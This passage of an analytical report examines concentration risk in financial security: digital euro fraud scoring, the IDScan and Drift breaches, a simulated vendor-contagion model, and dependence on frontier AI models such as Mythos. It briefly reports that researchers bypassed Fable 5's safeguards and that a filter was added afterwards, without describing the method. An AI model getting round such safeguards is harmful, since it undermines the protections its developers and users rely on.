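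The score would reflect how far a payment departs from the customer's usual behaviour and history, according to AML Intelligence, a financial crime news service. But the ECB's *Progress on the preparation phase of a digital euro*, published in October 2025, limits the central model to pseudonymised transaction data. The model would therefore resemble Hertha's payment system, which has data on many payments but little about the people making them. Hertha's results suggest that such a score would be a useful addition to a bank's own checks but a poor replacement for them.

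The bank formally makes the final decision, but the central model's score could determine it in practice for some payments. A bank that approved a payment with a very high risk score might struggle to justify that choice if the payment turned out to be fraudulent, so cautious banks could end up declining every payment above a certain score. Whether they do will depend heavily on how the rules divide liability for fraud.

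Feedzai (2025) puts the contract's estimated value at €79.1 million and its maximum value at €237.3 million. The accounting firm PwC is Feedzai's subcontractor. The agreement lasts four years, and the ECB can extend it to as many as 15 years. Signing it did not commit the ECB to any payment, because the ECB orders development work separately.

As of early December 2026, the digital euro does not exist and the EU has not passed the law it needs. Bonini's *Euro digitale, il Parlamento dice 'sì'* (2026) reported that the European Parliament voted in July to open negotiations with the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments. On 10 November, an ECB board member urged lawmakers to finish by the end of the year (EconoTimes, *ECB Urges EU Lawmakers to Complete Euro Cash and Digital Euro Rules*, 2026). Nine days later, Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l’UE rinvia l’accordo sulle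 regole* (2026) reported that talks had ended without a deal, with payment costs and access for people under sanctions still in dispute.

The ECB plans a digital euro pilot with 36 payment providers for the second half of 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026). The ECB aims to be ready to issue the currency in 2029. The pilot's users will be staff of the ECB and 19 national central banks, who are unlikely to attract or commit much fraud. The pilot could therefore test whether fraud scores arrive on time, but it will provide little evidence of whether they are accurate.

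### One blind spot for everyone

The argument against a central score is that its errors would reach every provider. A criminal who found a way past Feedzai's model could use it at any bank whose own checks also missed it. Criminals would therefore have a reason to study the model, and could probe it by opening wallets at several providers. An intruder at the vendor could do even more harm. A simulated breach of a fraud-screening vendor has explored this danger.

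The harm from a shared blind spot depends on how quickly someone notices it. In the earlier example of 100 banks, an average of two miss each new fraud pattern. If each bank has its own model and takes ten days to notice a pattern it missed, the average exposure is 2 × 10 = 20 bank-days per pattern. With one shared model and no other checks, most patterns cause no exposure, but one in 50 gets past all 100 banks. If the vendor also takes ten days to notice, that pattern causes 1,000 bank-days of exposure, and the average across all patterns is still 20.

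A vendor that noticed a missed fraud pattern within one day would cut the average exposure to 2 bank-days, a tenth of the average with separate models. But any pattern it missed would still cause 100 bank-days of exposure. To limit that to 20, the vendor would have to notice and correct the problem in about five hours. Fabara's "often within hours" would be fast enough if it also applies to frauds that Visa's own model has scored as safe. Those are the hardest for Visa to notice, because the first sign may be a customer's complaint weeks later.

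Card payments may be moving towards a single score as well. Mastercard offers to score payments on any network, according to its *Decision Intelligence* product page, and Finextra's *Visa launches AI powered fraud prevention tools* reports that Visa has opened its scoring to other networks' cards. A bank that issues both brands can now use one company's model for all its cards. That is simpler to run, but using two different models limited the damage when one had a blind spot. In March 2026, Mastercard also announced a foundation model that it expects to use across several product lines, so one flaw could affect several products.

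### What would work if the central score failed

Defenders of a central score can point to several safeguards. For the digital euro, these are at different stages:

| Safeguard | Status in late 2026 | Help in an outage | Help with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' own fraud checks | Documented in the ECB's plan | Yes | Yes, if they differ enough from the central model |
| A rule for payments without a score | No public rule found | Would help | No |
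| Settlement records kept in three regions | Documented as a design | Yes for settlement, unclear for scores | No |
| Payments without an internet connection | Documented as a design | Yes, between nearby devices | No |
| A second-ranked supplier | Documented in a signed agreement | Only in a very long one | Only if it ran in parallel |

Banks' own checks are the most valuable of these, but they may not be independent. Fabara describes banks adding their own models on top of Visa's score, but doesn't say how many do. A bank may have bought its model from FICO, which trained it on many of the same card payments that Visa and Mastercard score. If the bank instead bought its model from Feedzai, which sells fraud detection to banks, one company would supply both the central score and the check on it.

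Even a few banks with independent models could protect the rest, though. Suppose only ten banks have one, and each model has a 50% chance of catching a fraud that the central model misses. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000, so at least one bank would almost always have a case to report. The other banks benefit only if that report reaches Feedzai and changes the scores quickly, so the ECB has as much reason to set reporting deadlines as to set model standards.

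Fallback rules are the least developed safeguard. In October 2025 the ECB was still working on the part of its rulebook that covers risk. It has since updated the interim rulebook after reviewing more than 4,000 comments, but there seems to be no public rule for what banks should do when a fraud score doesn't arrive. Since banks make the final decision, they could use their own checks. A better rule would tell every bank in advance which payments to let through, so that none had to block everything, as some German banks reportedly did when PayPal's filter failed.

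The ECB plans to keep the settlement ledger in three regions of Europe, each with servers in several places, so that payments could continue if a whole region went down. It is not clear whether Feedzai's service would have the same protection. Extra data centres also don't protect against a bad update that all of them install, as Cloudflare's customers found. Offline payments would continue during an outage because they pass directly between two devices, but they never receive a central fraud score.

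Capgemini is a reasonable hedge against Feedzai failing to deliver, going bankrupt or leaving the project, but it would not help if fraud scoring suddenly stopped. The ECB signed agreements with both suppliers "to ensure contingency" and will approach Capgemini only if required. American Banker reports that development could take roughly two years.

The ECB could get more from the second supplier by paying it to score a copy of the same payments from the start. Banks would ignore its scores in normal times, but investigators could look for blind spots where the two models disagreed widely, and a working replacement would be available in an outage. The ECB does not appear to have proposed this. The extra cost would perhaps be close to that of a second contract of the same size. At Feedzai's estimated €79.1 million, that would add about 6% to the €1.3 billion the ECB expects to spend on development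 before issuing the first digital euro.

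## Breached vendors: two thefts and a simulation of the banking system

An intruder who breaches a shared vendor may be able to reach all its customers. In 2026, thieves copied driver's licence scans from IDScan, a US company that checks identity documents, and advertised more than 153 million of them for sale. A year earlier, thieves took access tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft, and used them to copy data from hundreds of organisations, including security companies. Neither theft appears to have stopped any customer's fraud scoring or threat monitoring. In a simulation published in September 2026, a breach of one AI vendor spreads to other vendors and costs the banking system $1.6 trillion.

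### Licence scans from IDScan

IDScan's customers include car rental companies, cannabis shops, gun stores and banks. Staff scan a visitor's ID, and the scan goes to IDScan's cloud, where the software uses it to verify later scans (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). IDScan says it carries out more than 21 million checks a month. Banks use identity checks alongside fraud scores to keep out impostors.

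On 1 September 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs, reported that a new criminal service called Nexus was selling the scans. Nexus also advertised more than 10 million other identity cards, 3 million travel documents and 579,000 medical cards. Some records included images of both sides of a licence in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light. Krebs searched for the licences of more than a dozen friends and relatives, with their permission. He found nine, and all nine people had travelled on or near the date stamped on their images. Several had rented cars from Hertz, which IDScan listed as a customer.

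The thieves said they had been copying data for over a year. IDScan's *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) says the intrusion lasted from 4 April to 2 September and affected only one product, VeriScan. Krebs's licence was scanned in June 2025, so if IDScan's dates are right, the company had kept the copy for at least nine months.

It is unclear how many people the theft affected. In a filing with the Illinois attorney general on 17 September, IDScan gave a preliminary estimate of 13 to 15 million. A breach filing reported later that month listed 13 million (Gonzales, 2026, *IDScan Breach Filing*). These estimates could match 153 million licence records if each person appeared about 11 times, which is plausible for a regular cannabis shop customer but not for someone who rents a car once a year. IDScan has not explained its estimate and says it has not seen all the stolen data because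 full access required payment.

Krebs's search suggests that the estimate of 15 million people is too low. The US has more than 230 million licensed drivers, so 15 million would be about one in 16. At that rate, Krebs should have found about one match among 15 friends and relatives, but he found nine. His group was not a random sample, since it included frequent travellers and his mother, who had been on the same trip. Even so, the true figure is probably well above 15 million, though below 153 million because some people were scanned more than once.

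### What the theft did to identity checks

IDScan's checks seem to have continued. Whittaker reports that the company restricted the connections between clients' software and its systems and shut some connections down, so some customers may have lost part of the service during the clean-up.

The theft did more lasting damage to the evidence used in identity checks. People commonly use a driver's licence to prove their identity when applying for credit. A criminal with a good scan could try using it at a bank that has never dealt with IDScan, so choosing a different vendor would not have protected that bank. The victim can get a new licence but cannot change the face shown on it. IDScan said in late September that it knew of no misuse of the data.

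Outsiders cannot easily tell which banks the theft affected. *Bank ID vendor traced to a dark web license sale* (Pape, 2026) reports that IDScan removed the web pages naming its bank and credit union integrations. One of IDScan's links to banks is through Jack Henry, which supplies the core software of many smaller US banks. That link uses a different product from VeriScan, so banks connected only that way may not have been affected.

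*IDscan's breach shines light on vendor risk in the age of AI* (Vigna, 2026) presents the theft as an example of the danger of having a few vendors serve a whole industry. Concentration did matter, but even with the same customers, IDScan would have had much less to steal if it had deleted each scan after checking it. *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Krebs has since found more than two dozen identity-checking companies that store scans, often by default, and that customers often have to pay extra to prevent this. In November, six members of Congress urged several of these companies to collect and keep as little personal data as possible.

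Customers could have asked IDScan how long it kept their visitors' scans, and the answer alone would have revealed most of the risk, but they had no realistic way to detect the intruders. IDScan itself learned of the breach around 1 September from information it received, partly from the FBI. It posted a notice three days later but told search engines not to list the page, according to Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*. IDScan markets its product as AI, but no public information suggests that a model's mistake let the thieves in.

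### Access tokens from Drift

Companies put Salesloft's Drift on their websites to turn visitors' questions into sales leads. Salesloft does not sell security products, but some of its customers do. Drift passes leads to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, and can also connect to services such as Slack and Google Workspace. It connects using access tokens, which let one service use another without asking for a password each time. Drift stored these tokens for its customers, so anyone who stole them could read whatever Drift was allowed to read.

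The intruders got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing software code, as early as March 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*. They later reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the theft, reports that the intruders copied large amounts of customer data between 8 and 18 August, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

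The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the breach might have affected. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) notes that Salesloft claims over 5,000 customers, so the thieves may have reached about one in seven. When Salesloft took Drift offline in September, only 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

The victims included Cloudflare, Zscaler and SpyCloud, which all sell security services, as Cyber Daily's *Salesloft Drift hack dates back to a March compromise* (2025) reported. At Cloudflare, the thieves copied the text of customers' support cases, into which customers sometimes paste passwords or keys. Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025) reports that Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all and saw no suspicious use. Cloudflare said the breach had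 not compromised its services or infrastructure, so its filtering of web traffic continued as normal.

The victims' own threat monitoring was badly placed to detect the theft. The data moved from one cloud service to another, so a sensor on an employee's laptop could not detect it. The thieves' activity in Salesforce looked like that of an application the customer had approved. Unusually large downloads did leave traces in Salesforce's logs, but someone had to be monitoring the logs to notice them.

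Drift is an AI product, but its AI does not seem to have caused the breach. A simple contact form that held the same tokens would have exposed the same data. Before the theft, customers could check which permissions they had given Drift and remove any it did not need, but they had no way to see that someone had been exploring Salesloft's systems since March.

### Leytes's simulated banking system

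Alex Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells fraud screening and money-laundering detection to banks. In Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, a simulated attacker breaks into one AI vendor, and the damage can spread to other vendors and then between banks. The simulated system has four layers:

1. AI vendors, each with a score for how critical it is, a market share and a typical time to fix a breach.
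2. Banks, each with assets, capital and a score for how much it depends on AI.
3. Debts between banks, through which one bank's trouble can cost another money.
4. Customer accounts, grouped by bank.

Leytes generated 60 vendors and 220 banks from random distributions. The banks consist of 13 global giants, 75 regional banks and 132 community banks. They have 2,476 service links to vendors and 1,400 exposures to one another. The average bank uses about 11 AI vendors, and the most popular vendor serves 194 banks.

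Each run of the simulation covers 25 to 30 days. On each day, an infected vendor can infect any other vendor that shares at least one bank with it. If α is the chance that one vendor infects another in a day, and m of the vendors it shares banks with are infected, then

chance that a healthy vendor becomes infected = 1 − (1 − α)^m.

Leytes sets α at 0.10, so a vendor with ten infected neighbours has a 65% chance of catching the infection on a given day. An infected vendor has an 18% chance of recovering each day, so recovery takes about five and a half days on average. Once recovered, it cannot be infected again.

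While a vendor is infected, it can harm each bank it serves. A bank's impairment runs from 0 (working normally) to 1. Each day,

chance of harm = 6 × (s / A) × (0.5 + d),

where s measures how much the bank uses the vendor, A is the bank's assets and d is its dependence on AI. Leytes describes s as a share of the bank's AI-driven operations, but dividing a share by assets would make the largest banks almost immune. The formula makes more sense if s is an amount of money. For a bank with average AI dependence and an s equal to 2% of its assets, the chance of harm would be about 11.5% a day. Each time harm occurs, the bank's impairment rises by between 0.10 and 0.35.

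Once a bank's impairment reaches 0.40, it starts to cause losses at the banks exposed to it. Each of them loses its exposure × 0.55 × the first bank's impairment, which counts as 1 if the first bank has defaulted. A bank defaults when its losses from other banks exceed 94% of its capital. A bank with $100 billion in assets and $13.5 billion in capital would default if it lost more than about $12.7 billion, for example on exposures of about $46 billion to banks that were all half impaired. Under these rules, a bank can default only because of trouble at other banks, not because of its own operational trouble.

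### What happened in the simulation

The damage depended heavily on which vendor Leytes chose to breach:

| Breached vendor | Vendors infected at the peak | Banks impaired at the peak | Banks that defaulted | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 6 | 12 | 0 | $0 |
| Middling | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | $194 billion |
| Top | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | $1,612 billion |
| Two top vendors together | Not given | 187 | Not given | $3,021 billion |

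A loss of $1,612 billion would wipe out about a quarter of the capital in the simulated system. The top vendors were about three times as critical as the middling ones by Leytes's score, but a breach of one caused about eight times the loss, partly because the top vendors served more of the largest banks. When the vendors took twice as long to recover, the mean loss from a top-vendor breach rose to $2,342 billion.

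Leytes also simulated a breach of ten minor vendors at once. It impaired about 27 banks and caused almost no loss, so Leytes concludes that concentration matters more than the number of vendors breached. This agrees with the simpler calculation in which a hundred banks share one fraud vendor and linked errors make the bad case much worse. Leytes's model also lets damage spread between vendors and between banks, and the huge losses depend on both.

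### When the infection would die out

Epidemiologists use the basic reproduction number, R0, for the number of people one sick person infects, on average, when nobody is immune. An outbreak can grow if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. For vendors, Leytes multiplies the daily chance of infection by k, the average number of neighbours, and divides by γ, the daily chance of recovery:

R0 = α × k / γ = 0.10 × 41 / 0.18 = 22.8.

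An R0 of 22.8 is higher than the usual estimates for measles. The formula overstates the number because it can count the same neighbour twice. Without that double counting, one infected vendor would infect about 16 others before it recovered, which is still enough for the outbreak to reach most of the 60.

The spread dies out if α × k is smaller than γ, so α has to be below 0.18 / 41 = 0.0044, or about 0.4% a day. In other words, a breached vendor with 41 neighbours must have less than about a 1 in 41 chance of infecting each of them before it recovers.

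| Daily chance that one vendor infects another | R0 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Leytes's setting) | 22.8 | Infection reaches most vendors |
| 1% | 2.3 | Infection can still spread widely |
| 0.44% | 1.0 | Threshold |
| 0.1% | 0.23 | Infection stops after 1.3 vendors on average |

Leytes gives no evidence for the 10% figure, and most of the result depends on it. The true figure could be a fiftieth as large, in which case the infection would die out.

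Leytes also argues that getting vendors to patch faster matters most in practice. But if α is 10%, patching cannot stop the spread. Even if every vendor recovered after one day, γ would be 1 and R0 would still be 4.1. Faster patching would reduce the damage, but keeping intruders from moving between vendors would reduce it far more.

The value k = 41 is also doubtful. k should be the average number of other vendors that share a bank with a given vendor, so with 60 vendors it can't be higher than 59. Each bank uses about 11 vendors and half the vendors serve at least 32 banks, so almost every pair of vendors should share a customer, which would put k close to 59. Leytes may have used the average number of banks per vendor instead, which is 2,476 / 60 = 41.3. With k = 59, R0 would be about 33 and the threshold about 0.3%, so the conclusion about α would hardly change.

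The limited spread of breaches at minor vendors is harder to explain. Even a vendor with a single average bank has about ten neighbours, and each of those has dozens. Under the published rules, an infection that started there would reach most of the system about nine times out of ten, but in Leytes's results it peaked at only six vendors on average. The simulation may include a rule that the paper does not describe, or the results may come from different settings. Until someone explains the gap, the contrast between top and minor vendors is less convincing than it looks in the table.

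### Whether the real breaches spread in this way

Intruders had access to IDScan for 151 days, by the company's dates. Nobody has publicly reported that they moved from IDScan into another vendor through a customer the two shared. IDScan has listed Hertz, Target and FedEx as clients, so it surely shares customers with more than ten other vendors. Even with only ten, if α were 0.44%, the chance that none of them became infected in 151 days would be about 1 in 800. If α were 10%, the chance would be practically zero.

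This is weak evidence, because it is one case and some breaches never come to light. The thieves may also never have tried to go further, since they wanted licence scans to sell. But on the little evidence there is, α looks closer to the bottom of the table than to the top.

Drift fits the model better in one respect, because the breach of one vendor reached several others. But Cloudflare, Zscaler and SpyCloud were exposed because they were Salesloft customers and had given Drift access to their data. In Leytes's model, two vendors can infect each other just because the same bank uses both. The thieves also copied records at these companies but did not take control of their products. Google warned that stolen keys could let the intruders move on to the victims' clients, which would have been the next stage of an epidemic. The 104 tokens at Cloudflare made this possible, but the company saw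 no sign that it happened.

Attacks sometimes pass from one vendor to another. In 2023, the security firm Mandiant traced a breach of 3CX, which makes office phone software, to tampered trading software from another company that a 3CX employee had installed. Mandiant said it had never before seen one software supply-chain attack lead to another. Since this was new to a leading investigator in 2023, it can hardly have a 10% chance of happening every day.

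Leytes concedes that the way a real infection spreads between vendors depends on shared code and login systems, not just shared customers. A map of those connections would be a better basis for the model. An infection could spread between two fraud vendors that rent the same cloud and use the same login provider, even if they have no banks in common.

Without spread between vendors, a breach of the top vendor would still expose 194 banks directly. It would probably cause far less damage than in the simulation, because each harm raises a bank's impairment by at most 0.35, and a bank passes on losses only once its impairment reaches 0.40. The same vendor would therefore have to harm a bank at least twice before it recovered, whereas in Leytes's runs dozens of infected vendors were harming banks at once. Setting α to zero would separate the effect of direct exposure from that of spread between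 vendors. Leytes does not report such a run, although the released code takes about two minutes on a laptop.

### Three kinds of attack with one effect

The simulated attacker can cut off a vendor's service, tamper with its model or steal its data. Leytes treats all three the same way once they reach the banks. This simplifies the simulation but removes most of the differences between the five forms of shared failure. Banks can switch to their own rules when a fraud filter stops, but they may lose money for weeks if someone alters it to ignore certain payments. After a data theft like the one at IDScan, the vendor's software can work perfectly while criminals use the stolen data at unrelated companies. In the simulation, that theft would have disrupted IDScan's customers and harmed others only if the disruption spread to them.

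The way the model converts operational trouble into financial loss is also doubtful. In the model, lenders to a bank that is 40% impaired lose 22% of what they have at stake, even if the bank still has the money and will pay a day late. When German banks blocked PayPal's debits in August 2025, many payments arrived late, but the money did not disappear. A long enough disruption could cause real losses through missed deadlines, fraud or customers withdrawing their savings. The size of those losses should depend on how long the disruption lasts and which service has failed.

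Leytes acknowledges much of this, saying that the data are not calibrated to any country or vendor and that nobody should read the figures as a forecast for a real institution. The $1,612 billion is therefore not an estimate of what a breach would cost. The simulation does give supervisors a reason to find out how many banks each vendor serves, which they could do with the vendor data they are starting to collect. But it doesn't show whether they should worry more about a breach of a fraud-scoring vendor than about a breach of a chatbot.

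Leytes's employer, NICE Actimize, also has an interest in the subject, because it sells the kind of service whose failure the paper describes. Concern about the risk could lead to more regulation of the company, but also to more business if banks responded by buying better monitoring. Neither possibility makes the model wrong, and other researchers can test it because the code is public.

### The early-warning model

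Leytes also trained a model to predict which vendors would cause a cascade if breached. It reached an AUROC of 0.817, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen dangerous vendor above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.805.

The lead of 0.012 is very small, and Leytes gives no margin of error for it. The model, CFC-GNN, averages the predictions of two ordinary methods and then adds a small bonus for vendors that serve many banks, although it is named after graph neural networks, which learn from the connections in a network. Leytes set the size of the bonus by hand. Without the bonus, the model scored 0.804, marginally below the random forest.

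The test itself is the larger problem. Leytes did not observe which vendors caused cascades in real life, because no such data exist. The labels came from random draws whose probabilities follow a formula:

log-odds of a cascade = −2.6 + 3.4 × severity + 0.045 × criticality + 0.021 × patch time.

The model receives information on all three quantities as inputs, so its task was largely to work out a formula from the formula's own terms, with some random noise added. The formula does not include the number of banks a vendor serves or any debt between banks. Serving many banks helps predict the labels mainly because Leytes gave critical vendors more customers when generating the system.

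Logistic regression did worst of the methods compared, with 0.697, even though it has the same mathematical form as the formula. Leytes summarised each vendor's past incidents before training, which may have hidden the simple relationship. On a second artificial system, generated the same way from a new random seed, CFC-GNN scored 0.791.

Leytes acknowledges that taking the labels from the same simulator biases the results upwards. A supervisor who used the score to require banks to hold extra capital, as the paper suggests, would be enforcing the formula's assumptions. A count of the banks that depend on each vendor would be easier to defend, because a vendor could check it and a bank could correct it.

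### A real attack on a supplier to US banks

The closest real-world test seems to be an attack that Antonis Kotidis and Stacey Schreft examined in *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (2022). It disrupted a technology company that served multiple US banks for several days. Using confidential daily data, they traced the attack's effects first to the company's customers and then to other banks.

The customers had trouble sending payments over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers, even though the Federal Reserve gave them extra time. Banks that did not use the company then received less money than usual and risked running short of funds for their own payments. They used their reserves or borrowed, and the disruption did not spread further.

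The study supports part of Leytes's argument, since an attack on one supplier affected banks that had never bought anything from it. But the harm spread through late payments, and the banks had ways to absorb it. In the simulation, the harm spreads through losses of capital, and banks cannot borrow, draw on reserves or ask the central bank to stay open later. Adding those options would probably prevent many of the simulated defaults.

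A large attack on a bad day could still overwhelm these defences. Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee used US payment data to model such a case in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2022), which Leytes cites. They estimated that an attack on any one of the five most active banks would affect 38% of the payment network on average. The disruption would be far larger if other banks held on to their cash. They also warned that shared suppliers connect banks that otherwise have little to do with each other. Their study is also a simulation, but its figures deserve more weight than Leytes's because it starts from real payments.

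Neither study covers a fraud vendor whose scores have been wrong for weeks because of tampering. Payments would still arrive on time, so no cash shortage would alert the banks. Borrowing could cover a late payment, but it would not replace money that had gone to criminals. Banks would have to discover the tampering from their own fraud losses, and a bank that had kept its own fraud model would probably notice first.

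## Security work that runs on a few frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and only a few companies make them. Security teams have begun using them to find flaws in software, sort alerts and investigate attacks. Customers can lose access to a model even when it works properly and its developer hasn't been breached. In 2026, the US government twice issued orders that stopped organisations from using Anthropic's models.

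### What defenders use the models for

Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), list five uses of AI in cyber defence: detecting threats, catching fraud, responding to incidents, finding flaws in code and reporting risks to managers. Conventional machine learning already does much of the first two. Frontier models add most to work that involves reading and reasoning:

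- Finding flaws in code. The model reads a program, looks for mistakes that an attacker could exploit, and runs tests to check them. Engineers then confirm each flaw and write a patch.
- Sorting alerts. The model reads an alert and the related logs, then either closes the alert or passes it to an analyst.
- Investigating incidents. The model gathers records from several systems, works out what an intruder did, and suggests which computers to isolate.

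If the model goes down, a search for flaws can usually wait a week, but alerts can't. Suppose a hospital group receives 10,000 alerts a day, a model closes 95% of them, and the analysts have time to review 600. They can review all 500 that the model leaves open, but during an outage they can review only 6% of the day's alerts, even though every sensor still works.

Competing products can use the same model. Microsoft's Security Copilot, an assistant for security analysts, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 when it launched in 2023, and any other vendor could pay for access to the same model and build a similar assistant. Customers can also get the same model from several suppliers. Anthropic sells its Claude models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a bank with two products on two clouds may still depend on one developer. Anthropic has also announced an alliance with DXC,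 an IT services company that will integrate Claude into systems used by banks and airlines, so some of those airlines may come to rely on Anthropic without signing a contract with it.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

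Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners included the security and networking companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, and the three big cloud providers, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services. The others were Apple, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

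CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell competing endpoint sensors, were using the same model, Mythos, to search for weaknesses. Their products do not necessarily run on it. The planned tasks included testing software and securing endpoints, and a sensor tested this way keeps working if the model becomes unavailable. But if all three companies came to rely on Mythos to check their code, a flaw it missed could remain in all their products.

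JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. Other banks could still benefit, because a patch for Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it. But they could not use the model on software they had built themselves, which makes up much of what a bank runs.

OpenAI runs a comparable programme called Daybreak. Adrian and colleagues report that shortly after Mythos, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber, security models with broadly similar abilities. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, describes both programmes in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Both give access to selected technology companies, security vendors, financial institutions and governments. The ESRB adds that some developers have tightly restricted access, while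 others have set up tiers that admit more users.

### European banks wait for access

Early access went mainly to US institutions. According to the ESRB, institutions in a few other jurisdictions got access next, but at that stage neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given access to anyone in the EU. Both later gave access to some EU institutions, though not in every member state.

European authorities were therefore warning banks about models that most of those banks could not try. In May, the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA said that frontier models' cyber abilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve" (Insurance Journal, *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The ECB asked the largest euro-area banks to assess the threat and write an action plan by 31 October.

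A bank without access can still do most of what such a plan would contain, including patching faster, dividing its network into sections and rehearsing recovery. But it has more trouble learning which flaws an attacker with a similar model would find first.

### The shutdown of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either one, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, later explaining in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

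The government acted after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion, says several weaker models could also find the flaws that Fable 5 was reported to have found. Anthropic also says the US government's AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Security teams lost access to Anthropic's Mythos when the government ordered its suspension. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes a former White House cyber official as saying that companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations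 earlier that month.

There seem to be no public reports that the shutdown stopped anyone's fraud scoring or threat monitoring. That is only mildly reassuring, because the models were three days old and few companies could have built them into a product. Anthropic's other models kept running, so customers could switch back to them. The risk of disruption would be much greater if a hospital lost a model it had used to sort alerts for two years.

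Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government at that point to extend access to other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, so a European bank in the programme probably waited longer than an American one.

After the episode, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. When the filter blocks a request, an older model answers it instead. The filter has a threshold, like a fraud score, and a change made for one reported problem increased false alarms for all customers at once.

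### Access by application

Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access, according to an update on its Glasswing page. Each level includes Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer of the filters that block security work. Existing Glasswing members move to a level called Specialized Access.

This is fairer than an invitation, since a regional hospital group can at least apply, but the developer still decides who counts as a defender. A security vendor whose product needs the reduced filters now depends on the developer's approval as well as a working service, and its customers may not know about either dependency. A buyer could ask the vendor which model the product uses, whether it needs special access, and what the product does if that access ends.

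### Attack, defence and dependence

The ESRB adopted a formal warning about frontier models on 25 June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were switched off. It had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

The *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) describes three imbalances: leading developers are mostly outside the EU, attackers gain more than defenders at first, and large banks can adapt more easily than small ones. The accompanying report names Mistral, in France, as the only prominent developer headquartered in the EU.

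The main argument that attackers will gain first is that they can act faster than defenders. Software companies have often had 90 days to fix a serious flaw before anyone published it, and attackers then needed days or weeks to turn it into a working attack. The ESRB says frontier models can do that work in minutes or hours. Attackers can use a model immediately, while a bank has to test each patch, wait for its suppliers and keep its payments running. In the longer term, the ESRB expects defenders to gain more, because they can find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

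The best evidence for the speed of change is a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. The ESRB reports that models from late 2025 completed 34% of the attack on average, while the latest ones can complete all of it. The simulated network is probably easier to attack than a bank whose staff notice and respond, so the result is better evidence of progress than of how many real attacks would succeed.

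Adrian and colleagues also cite CrowdStrike's finding that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they controlled to another. The IMF note gives this as a 65% reduction in a year, but CrowdStrike's average for 2024 was 48 minutes, so the time fell by about 40%. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and an average across its own cases may not represent banks.

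If attackers become faster, the case for delaying updates gets weaker, because an attack during the delay becomes more likely. But frontier models also lead to more patches, and each patch could cause a crash. The ESRB expects banks to face this choice between updating quickly and waiting, and its report cites the CrowdStrike update of July 2024 as an example of the damage a faulty update can do.

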